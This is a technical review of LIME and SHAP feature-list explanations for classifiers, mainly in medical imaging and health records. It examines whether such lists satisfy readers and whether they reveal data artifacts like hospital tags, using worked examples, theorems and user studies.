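# Short feature-list explanations of classifiers: whether people find them satisfying, and whether they reveal artifacts

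## Feature lists, justifications and artifacts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as patient records into "flu" and "not flu" or chest radiographs into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and the larger ones have so many interacting parameters that even their developers cannot tell by inspecting them why a particular patient got a particular label. The field of explainable AI tries to supply these reasons. One of the most common kinds of explanation is a short list of features (properties of the input, such as a symptom, a lab value or a word), each with a weight for how much it counted for or against one prediction. Such a list looks much like the reasons a doctor would give. Researchers have studied whether people find these lists satisfying and whether the lists help people notice that a classifier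 has learned a quirk of its training data instead of the disease.

The standard example of such a list comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Its opening figure shows a hypothetical case in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. A doctor sees sneeze and headache marked as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the doctor to compare the list with what she already knows about flu and accept or reject the prediction accordingly.

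LIME is a post-hoc method, which means it explains a classifier that has already been trained, without changing it. It is also local, explaining one prediction at a time. Roughly, it collects the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the patient's record and fits a simple weighted sum to them. This sum is called a local surrogate explanation because it imitates the classifier near a single case and is used to explain it. The short feature list shows the few features with the largest weights. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the other popular method, scores each feature by its contribution to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Both are feature attribution methods, which give every input feature a score. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, post-hoc methods dominate current clinical AI, and developers have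 applied LIME and SHAP to predictions of mortality and sepsis, among other things.

When the input is an image, software usually shows the attribution as a heatmap of highlighted regions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a highlighted kidney doesn't show whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same spot, whereas a body mass index or glucose value from a health record has a clear meaning on its own. A finding about heatmaps is therefore only indirect evidence about short lists.

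### What the flu list could be

A reader can take the flu list as a justification, as a report of influence, or as a description of the internal computation.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. A justification of a prediction can therefore give reasons that support the prediction but did not produce it. Early expert systems printed the rules they had applied as explanations. Users found this inadequate, so developers turned to justifications, which some researchers credited with better adoption. However, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) warns that a justification can aim to persuade more than to inform.

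Saying that a feature influenced the classifier's output is a stronger claim, and it can be tested. If "sneeze" raised the score for flu, deleting it from the record should lower that score.

A short feature list does not describe a classifier's internal computation, meaning the operations by which it got from the record to the score. In an example from *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), LIME gave the word "no" the highest weight when a neural network labelled a medical report as showing no abnormality. Even if the word did drive the output, the network may have tied "no" to the finding named after it, as a radiologist would, or it may have done something closer to counting negations. The list would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require an account that follows the operations inside the network, which Oh and Jin (2026) call a circuit-level account in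 *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*.

People's justifications for a decision can also differ from what influenced it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes a manager who turns down a technical upgrade, citing a lack of money. Money really is short, but the manager is actually worried about how the upgrade would affect their own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to refuse, but it is a poor guide to the manager's behaviour because finding the money would not change the answer.

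This also applies to the flu list. A classifier might rely on the code of the clinic where a record originated, because one walk-in clinic supplied most of the flu patients in the training data. Suppose someone fits a surrogate to the classifier's outputs on past patients, using only symptoms as inputs. Sneeze gets a large weight because patients at the walk-in clinic sneeze more than others. The doctor then sees a list of symptoms that agrees with medical textbooks. The list justifies the diagnosis but doesn't report what influenced the classifier, whose output would have been different if the same patient had gone to another clinic with the same symptoms.

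LIME avoids this particular problem because its altered copies delete the sneeze and leave the clinic unchanged. But nothing guarantees that an approximation uses the same features as the model it approximates, as Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) note in *To explain or not to explain?*. A measurement of this gap has to come from a different form of explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined language models that answer clinical questions and cite medical concepts in support. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms the models cited had driven the answer, and only 31.8% of the 170 anatomical concepts had. The models wrote these explanations in their own words, so the percentages can't be used as the error rate of a LIME list, but they show that most of the medically sensible reasons given for an answer can be ones that didn't drive it.

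### Fidelity, plausibility and satisfaction

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does. (Many papers call it faithfulness.) When the explanation is itself a model, fidelity has a simple numerical form, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as an accuracy score for the imitation. For a classifier $f$, a surrogate $g$ and $N$ test cases,

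$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)],$$

the share of cases on which the two give the same output. For a local surrogate the cases should lie near the patient in question. Agreement in outputs is weaker than it sounds. The symptom surrogate above could agree with the clinic-code classifier on most past patients and still have the reasons wrong. To get from matching outputs to matching reasoning one needs a further assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They do not endorse everything that rests on such assumptions, and they treat fidelity as a matter of degree, because an explanation shorter than the model has to lose something.

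Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a knowledgeable reader expects. Researchers often measure it by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, or by asking people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. Satisfaction is how good, sufficient or clear the reader rates the explanation.

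Fidelity, plausibility and satisfaction can vary independently because they depend on different things. Fidelity depends only on the classifier and the explanation. Plausibility depends on the explanation and the reader's medical knowledge, so it stays the same if the same list is given for a different classifier. Satisfaction depends on what the reader cares about, which may be brevity or wording. For example, an engineer looking for faults could be satisfied by a faithful list with a patient's ID number at the top, even though it is medically implausible.

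Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would carry no information about how the model reached any prediction. So neither ratings nor better decisions can establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation that someone, such as a judge, takes for the model's actual reasoning.

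### Artifacts and held-out accuracy

An artifact is a trace of how the data were collected that predicts the label but has no bearing on the condition being diagnosed. One example is the tag in the corner of a radiograph that identifies the hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the radiographs in a collection come from a referral hospital where 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and half come from a general hospital where 10% do. A classifier that uses only the tag can label every radiograph from the referral hospital "pneumonia" and every other one "no pneumonia". It will be right on 80% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 85% overall.

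Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. If they set aside a random portion of the same collection, the tag predicts pneumonia there as well as it did in training, and the classifier scores 85% again. A bigger held-out set only makes that estimate more precise. At a third hospital, whose films carry an unfamiliar tag or none, the classifier has no basis for a prediction. The link between tag and label is a spurious correlation, which means it exists in the data but is liable to disappear where people use the classifier.

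Ribeiro and colleagues measured a drop of this kind in a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on a new set of web pages, 819 on each topic, where guessing would give 50%. One cause was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts containing it were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

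Short feature lists might reveal artifacts that held-out accuracy misses. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the diagnosis. They argue that this would be very hard to spot from predictions and raw data but much easier with a list, because the ID would appear among the reasons. This was an expectation, but they did test the general idea on photographs of wolves and huskies. Amann and colleagues also say one benefit of explanations is that users can verify that a system does not rely on artifacts.

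This hope ties detection to satisfaction, since it assumes that a reader who finds the list clear enough to use will see an odd feature in it and distrust the model. For that to happen, the artifact has to be something the list can name, and its weight has to be large enough to put it among the few features shown. The reader then has to recognise it as odd and blame the model instead of inventing a medical reason for it. Even a perfectly faithful list doesn't help the reader recognise the artifact. Oh and Jin observe that even with a reliable model and a faithful explanation, nothing distinguishes features that bear on the phenomenon from useful accidents of the training data. A hospital tag gets a weight just as a shadow on the lung does, so the reader has to know already which one is a sign of disease.

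The hope matters most for an unannounced artifact, one the person inspecting the classifier hasn't been told to look for. Someone who already suspects the tag can crop it out and see whether the predictions change, without an explanation. Satisfying explanations could also make artifacts harder to detect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations from language models can hide spurious correlations, and a tidy list of symptoms could plausibly do the same.

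### The dispute over requiring explanations in medicine

Ethicists and clinicians have argued for years over whether medical AI should have to be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on decision-support systems. Seventeen supported requiring explainability by default and 27 did not, though according to 10 of the 27, the answer could depend on context, such as the risk involved. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

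Proponents of requiring explanations argue first that clinicians are responsible for their decisions, so a doctor who acts on a prediction must be able to defend doing so. When the prediction contradicts her own diagnosis, a label alone doesn't help her work out which is wrong. Some proponents add that patients cannot properly consent to a recommendation that nobody can explain.

The philosopher Alex John London, the opponent whom both reviews single out, replies that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen and lithium because trials show that they help, and consent has traditionally covered risks and benefits, not mechanisms. In his view, asking more of software would be a double standard. Proponents answer that a drug's effects carry over to new settings more reliably than a model's accuracy does. Their example is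 a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but was then used at a hospital in Thailand where poor lighting made many images ungradable. This example seems to support testing at each site at least as much as it supports explanations. Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between testing and explanations, and suggest that explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

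Opponents also worry about accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen treat this as a point about optimisation, since a search confined to explainable models can at best equal a search through all models. This applies to models simple enough for people to read directly. A post-hoc list doesn't change the classifier or reduce its accuracy, so the objection to it has to be that it misleads. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model, and she wants directly readable models for high-stakes decisions. Hatherley and colleagues respond that human experts' explanations often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments, and that we rely on them anyway. This defends the list fairly well as a justification, but less well as a way to find artifacts, which requires knowing what influenced the output.

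Whether explanations help to find biases is an empirical dispute. In the review by Freyer and colleagues, proponents hold that they do. Opponents hold that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and one adds that a post-hoc method could supply a respectable reason for a biased decision. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, would give explanations to the people who audit and monitor these systems. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, calls for studies that compare people with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same, and that count the errors people catch as well as collecting their ratings.

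## Theory: how the list is fitted and what it can omit

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a leaked patient ID to appear in a feature list. Whether an artifact appears depends on what LIME varies when it probes the classifier, how it fits the weights, and how many weights it keeps.

### How LIME builds a list

LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. The parts are words in a text, and super-pixels (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image. The classifier may work on single pixels or on long numerical codes for words, but the list can include only these parts. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which parts an altered copy of the case still has, so the string for the original is all ones.

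LIME makes these copies by removing a random number of randomly chosen parts, so some copies are almost complete and others almost empty. It removes words by deleting them and image patches by painting them gray. Then it sends every copy to the classifier and records the output, for example the probability of pneumonia. It uses only these outputs, so it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per case in their simulations.

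Each copy $z$ of the original case $x$ gets a proximity weight,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls as the copy loses more parts. With a small bandwidth, only copies that are nearly complete count for much.

The last step is to fit the surrogate $g$, a weighted sum of the ones and zeros in $z'$. From a family $G$ of simple models, LIME looks for

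$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation, measured as a weighted squared loss over the copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

The fit gives the most weight to mismatches on copies close to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ measures the surrogate's complexity. For texts and images, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ parts and infinite otherwise, which limits the list to $K$ parts.

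Finding the best $K$ features by trying every set would take too long (there are more than ten billion ways to choose ten patches out of fifty). LIME therefore uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total absolute size of the weights. When the penalty is high, all the weights are zero, and as it falls, features enter the sum one after another. LIME keeps $K$ features chosen this way and then refits their weights by least squares without the penalty, which would otherwise shrink them.

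Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of this design. First, the parts may be unable to express what the classifier responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of patches explains the label, because the tint is everywhere. The overall contrast of one hospital's scanner would be a medical equivalent. Second, the classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the case, that no weighted sum is faithful to it. For example, if a classifier responds only when exactly one of two marks is present, and every combination counts equally, the surrogate gives both marks a weight of zero. The surrogate then fits badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

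LIME's developers tested the fidelity of its lists on product-review classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME lists of ten words recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. The test was favourable to LIME because a ten-word list had room for every word a classifier used for a given review.

### How SHAP differs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and SHAP both fit a weighted sum over the present and absent parts of an input. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered copy of the input. LIME's inventors chose its proximity weights by judgment, while Lundberg and Lee started from three properties they wanted the scores to have. The scores plus a base value must equal the classifier's output for the case exactly. An absent part must get a score of zero.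 If the classifier changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination of parts, its score must not fall.

Only one set of scores has all three properties, the Shapley values from game theory. For a case with $M$ parts, the score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known. In words: reveal the parts one at a time, note how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives, and average this change over every possible order.

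The same numbers come out of a LIME-style regression if a copy with $|z'|$ parts present gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

With ten parts, a copy that keeps one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. So SHAP gives high weight to both nearly empty and nearly complete copies, whereas LIME favours only the nearly complete ones. SHAP also has no cap $K$. It scores every feature, so a short SHAP list is one that someone has truncated, and its scores no longer add up to the prediction.

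### A tag the list shows, and the same tag left out

Two invented classifiers show what these procedures can miss. To keep the arithmetic simple, every combination of removals is weighted equally. LIME comes close to equal weighting only when its bandwidth is large.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier outputs 0.9 whenever a film carries a certain hospital's tag. On other films it starts from 0.1 and adds 0.4 for an opacity in the lung and 0.2 for an effusion (fluid around the lung):

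$$f = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if the tag is present,}\\ 0.1 + 0.4\,\text{opacity} + 0.2\,\text{effusion} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

LIME explains a film that has the tag, an opacity and an effusion. There are eight possible copies.

| | Neither sign kept | Opacity kept | Effusion kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tag removed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

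When all copies count equally, the fitted weight of a part is the average output with it minus the average output without it. The weight is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the tag, 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2 for opacity, and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for effusion. The tag therefore comes first on the list, as Ribeiro and colleagues would hope.

The rest of the list is harder to interpret. Removing only the opacity leaves the output at 0.9, so the opacity's weight of 0.2 comes entirely from copies that have also lost the tag. A doctor could easily conclude that the classifier had combined the tag with two sound medical signs, when on this film the tag alone was enough. SHAP gives the same three weights if its base value is 0.1, the output when every part is removed, and the base value and weights add up to 0.9. LIME's constant term is 0.25, so its surrogate gives 1.05 for the film, which isn't a possible probability. For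 the same film and classifier, if LIME used a bandwidth so small that only the original and the copies missing a single part counted, the weights would be 0.2 for the tag and zero for the two signs.

Suppose a film has an opacity and an effusion but no tag. The classifier outputs 0.7, and the list gives opacity a weight of 0.4 and effusion a weight of 0.2. These weights describe exactly how the output changes when parts of this film are removed. They don't show that adding a tag would raise the output to 0.9, because LIME for text and images only removes what is present.

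LIME treats tables differently because every record has an entry in every column. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the procedure. LIME cuts each numerical column into bins, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data. For each altered copy, it picks a random bin in every column and draws a new value from that bin. It then records a one if the new value is in the same bin as the patient's own and a zero if it isn't. A patient with low sodium is therefore compared with copies whose sodium is medium or high, rather than with copies that have no sodium value.

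If the invented classifier used a table with a yes-or-no column for the tag, some copies of an untagged patient would be marked "yes". With all combinations counted equally, the list would be "no tag" −0.5, opacity 0.2, effusion 0.1. SHAP can also score an absent value in a table. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the model's weight times the feature's difference from its average. If the tag has a weight of 0.5 and 30% of patients have it, an untagged patient gets 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. So a list made from a health record, unlike a list of image patches, can reveal an artifact on a case that lacks it.

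### An artifact spread over many parts

The second classifier responds to something diffuse, such as a grain that one scanner leaves across the whole film. Ten patches carry the grain, and each adds a little:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2\,\text{opacity} + 0.1\,\text{effusion} + 0.05\sum_{j=1}^{10}\text{patch}_j.$$

With everything present, the output is 0.9, which is 0.8 above the starting value. The grain accounts for 0.5 of that increase. But no single patch has a weight above 0.05, so a two-item list shows opacity and effusion and omits the grain.

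The surrogate's measured fit does little to reveal what the list omits. A common measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the classifier's outputs across the copies that the surrogate reproduces. A part with weight $w$ that is present in half the copies contributes $w^2/4$ to the variance. Opacity and effusion together contribute 0.0125, and the ten patches together contribute 0.00625, so the two-item list has an $R^2$ of 0.0125/0.01875, or 0.67.

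The fit looks fairly good because LIME removes the patches independently. A typical copy keeps about five of the ten, so the grain's contribution usually stays close to 0.25, and the surrogate's constant term absorbs that average. If the same total of 0.5 came from one patch, the list that omitted it would have an $R^2$ of only 0.17. Spreading the total over $m$ equal patches gives $R^2 = m/(m+5)$, which is 0.91 for fifty patches. Dividing the image more finely therefore makes the list look more faithful, even though the artifact affects the prediction as much as before.

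A reader could detect the omission by comparing the two-item surrogate's output for the original film, 0.65, with the classifier's 0.9. A SHAP display that added up the unlisted scores would also reveal it, by showing 0.5 in a row for "everything else". Neither check would identify what was missing. A longer list would help somewhat, since a list of six would include four of the ten patches, but a reader might still mistake them for lung tissue.

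### Choosing which cases to read

Even an artifact that would top the list goes unseen unless someone inspects a case that contains it. Suppose 2% of films carry the tag. A reader who inspects $n$ films chosen at random sees at least one tagged film with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. This is 11% for six films and 64% for fifty. The reader would have to inspect 149 films to reach 95%.

Ribeiro and colleagues saw that readers have limited patience and proposed a way to choose cases for them, called submodular pick. It begins by producing lists for a whole pool of cases. Each feature $j$ then gets an overall importance,

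$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is its weight in the list for case $i$. The method builds up a small set of cases one at a time, and each time adds the case whose list contributes the most importance from features that the set doesn't yet cover. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

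The method can be much better than chance at finding a rare artifact because repeating a feature adds nothing to the coverage score. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 cases, the tag has a weight of 0.5 in 20 lists and opacity has a weight of 0.2 in 400. Their importances are then about 3.2 and 8.9. The method covers opacity first, but once a chosen list includes it, showing it again in further lists adds nothing. In a table with fifteen columns, a handful of lists may well cover every column, including the tag.

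With thousands of words, however, many ordinary features will have an importance above 3.2, and the reader's budget may run out before the method reaches the artifact. The pick also depends on the lists it is given. If the pool contains no tagged film, or the cap $K$ has cut the artifact from every list, the artifact has an importance of zero and the method will not select it.

The method is harder to apply to images because the third patch of one film has nothing to do with the third patch of another, whereas the word "Posting" is the same feature in every document. The method would need some way to match patches across images, perhaps by colour, which Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work. It can also be slow, because every case in the pool needs a list before the picking starts. In 2016 they reported about ten minutes per image for a large neural network, or roughly a week for 1,000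 images.

They tested submodular pick in a simulation with planted artifacts. Each of ten artificial features appeared in 10% of the training texts of one class and 20% of the other, but equally often in both classes of the final test texts. When the simulated reader saw only a few lists, it chose the better of two classifiers much more reliably with submodular pick than with random cases. However, these artifacts were fairly common, and the simulation treated every planted feature in a list as untrustworthy, whereas a human reader would have to work out which features to distrust.

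### Four conditions for detection

The need to read a suitable case joins the requirements mentioned earlier. For a reader to discover an artifact, four things have to be true of at least one list:

1. The case behind it carries the artifact, or is a table row in which the artifact's absence can get a weight.
2. The parts that the list can name are able to express the artifact.
3. The artifact's weight is among the $K$ largest.
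4. The reader recognises it as something the classifier should not be using.

The list shows no artifact for the untagged film because the artifact isn't there. It omits the sepia tint because no patch can express it, and the scanner grain because each patch ranks too low to be included.

A single list has to meet all the conditions, so modest losses at each step multiply. If 2% of films carry a tag, half of their lists show it, and the reader recognises it half the time, then one list in 200 leads to a discovery. Assuming the lists succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one discovery in fifty random films is 22%, compared with 64% if every tagged film led to one. Researchers have since planted artifacts in classifiers to measure how often real explanations and readers fail.

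### How stable the weights are

The worked examples used exact weights. LIME estimates them from a random sample of copies, using a chosen bandwidth, so whether an artifact ranks among the top $K$ could depend on the sample or the bandwidth.

Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the tabular version mathematically for a linear classifier, and much of what they found is reassuring. The fitted weights are proportional to the classifier's true sensitivities, features the classifier doesn't use get weights close to zero, and the weights stabilise with enough copies.

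However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the bandwidth. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the classifier was $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that it ignored. The two active features have equal influence, yet LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The bandwidth at which a feature disappears depends on where the patient's value lies within its bin. An artifact could vanish the same way, and running LIME again with more copies wouldn't bring it back. Their analysis measures distance a little differently from the standard software. It also leaves out the cap on the number of features, though they expect a cap to make features more likely to vanish.

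Later papers extended this work to the versions that people use. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, studied the default software for tables and confirmed that it treats linear functions properly. They also found that it can mislead when the classifier divides the input space into regions with a constant output in each, as decision trees do. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the weights exactly for a large number of copies and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the classifier's output varies smoothly, a patch's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is another attribution method, which adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.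 These favorable results mostly concern simple or smooth classifiers, and people rarely need LIME for the simple ones.

It is less clear how many copies are enough. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's weights come close to their final values once the number of copies exceeds a bound that contains the factor $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor alone is about a trillion, compared with the 15,000 copies in the original simulations. The proof doesn't show that LIME needs this many copies, but its guarantee doesn't cover ordinary use. Developers have responded with modified versions of LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites some that model local non-linearity and one designed to give consistent lists for health-risk predictions.

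When features have nearly equal weights, even small errors can change which ones are listed. In the scanner example, four of the six listed patches come from a group of ten with identical true weights, so which four appear depends on sampling noise. Two runs would share only 1.6 of the four on average.

### Disagreement between methods

A reader might trust a list more if LIME and SHAP both produced it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. Nearly all thought the weights couldn't be compared across methods, so by disagreement they meant different features, a different order or different signs.

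Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that two top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The paper then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, news texts and photographs.

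Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 when they listed eleven words to explain a neural network that classified news sentences. Agreement was higher on a table of criminal defendants, but that table has only seven features, so two lists of five drawn at random would share 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 0.71. Agreement was lower on a table of loan applicants with twenty features. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which super-pixels mattered, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Methods that score single pixels hardly agreed. The rank correlation between two of them was 0.001, but this figure compares heatmaps and does not apply to lists of patches.

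In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants saw pairs of conflicting bar charts for the defendants and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Disagreement doesn't show that either list is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that there is usually no answer to which one is correct, because each method defines importance through its own choices, such as what counts as removing a feature and which copies count as nearby. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices with each attribution. The tag example supports their argument, since the two bandwidths produced lists that accurately summarized different sets of copies. But a doctor can't learn from a list of assumptions whether the tag mattered. She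 would also have to know which choice matches her question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a more practical approach, training the classifier so that different explanation methods agree about it to an adjustable degree. This avoids conflicting lists, but lists can agree without being faithful to the classifier. On the untagged film, for example, LIME and SHAP agree completely, and both omit the tag.

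Retraining the model can also change a list. In a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They attribute the instability to correlated features. If two columns carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on one after the first training run and on the other after the next. They studied rankings averaged over many cases, not lists for single patients. If the same holds for those lists, then when a tag and a scanner setting both identify the same hospital, which one the list shows may depend on chance.

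### What an attribution can prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents the most direct theoretical challenge. One of its examples is a watermark on an X-ray. A reader sees the watermark's score and has to decide whether the classifier's output depends on the watermark. Sensitivity is the chance that she says yes when it does, and specificity is the chance that she says no when it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the classifiers she might be facing.

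The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A linear method, in their sense, gives each feature the score it would get alone whenever the classifier simply adds up separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and LIME does not. For any such method, if the class of possible classifiers is moderately rich, as neural networks are,

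$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A reader who ignores the scores can reach this limit by flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 and 0.5, or by always saying yes.

A SHAP score can mislead. In a linear model, the score for age is $w(x - E[x])$, which is zero for a patient of exactly average age, however large $w$ is. Age would also score zero if the classifier ignored it. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof is more general. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, they construct a classifier that has both by adjusting what it does elsewhere, so a reader cannot infer anything about that behaviour from the score.

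This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce such classifiers. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores could identify the features whose small changes moved the output most. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and a version of LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

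These experiments differ considerably from a doctor reading a short list. Their version of LIME added small random noise to the raw values instead of removing parts of the input, and it did not cap the number of features listed. Each image feature was a single pixel. The displayed results cover changes of at most 10% of a feature's range, whereas a tag is usually either present or absent. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no column. But it does undermine the common reading of a SHAP score near zero as proof that a feature made no difference.

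*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem depends on complicated classifiers, and proves that attribution can also fail for very simple ones if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. In the scanner example, the ten patches would get a single score of 0.5 and head the list, provided that something puts them in one group.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of classifiers that could have produced it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the classifier could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. What a reader can learn from a list therefore depends on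 what she can already assume about the classifier. All of these results concern honest use, but Krishna and colleagues review earlier work showing that people can also build classifiers and explanations to mislead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to find out and then querying the classifier directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, as long as the classifier's output doesn't change too abruptly. For a single feature, the same formula gives five queries. Both figures assume that someone has already picked out the pixels to test, which nobody has done when the artifact is unannounced.

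## Psychology experiments and ratings: which explanations people find satisfying

A feature list can omit an artifact and still satisfy its readers. Developers of such lists usually assume that people like short explanations, which is one reason for LIME's cap $K$. Psychologists tested this assumption before LIME existed, mostly with explanations of illnesses and everyday events, and got mixed results. More recently, computer scientists have asked clinicians to rate explanations of working classifiers.

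### Few causes or many

*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, describes an experiment by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall in which participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Some explanations accounted for a single symptom, for example that she had stopped exercising (weight gain) or had mononucleosis (fatigue). Another combined all the separate causes. Participants preferred the broader explanation that she was pregnant, which accounted for all three symptoms.

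Pregnancy explains more than any single-symptom cause, and as much as the combination while needing only one cause. But it is also much more likely than several unrelated conditions at once, so participants may have chosen the most probable explanation rather than the simplest.

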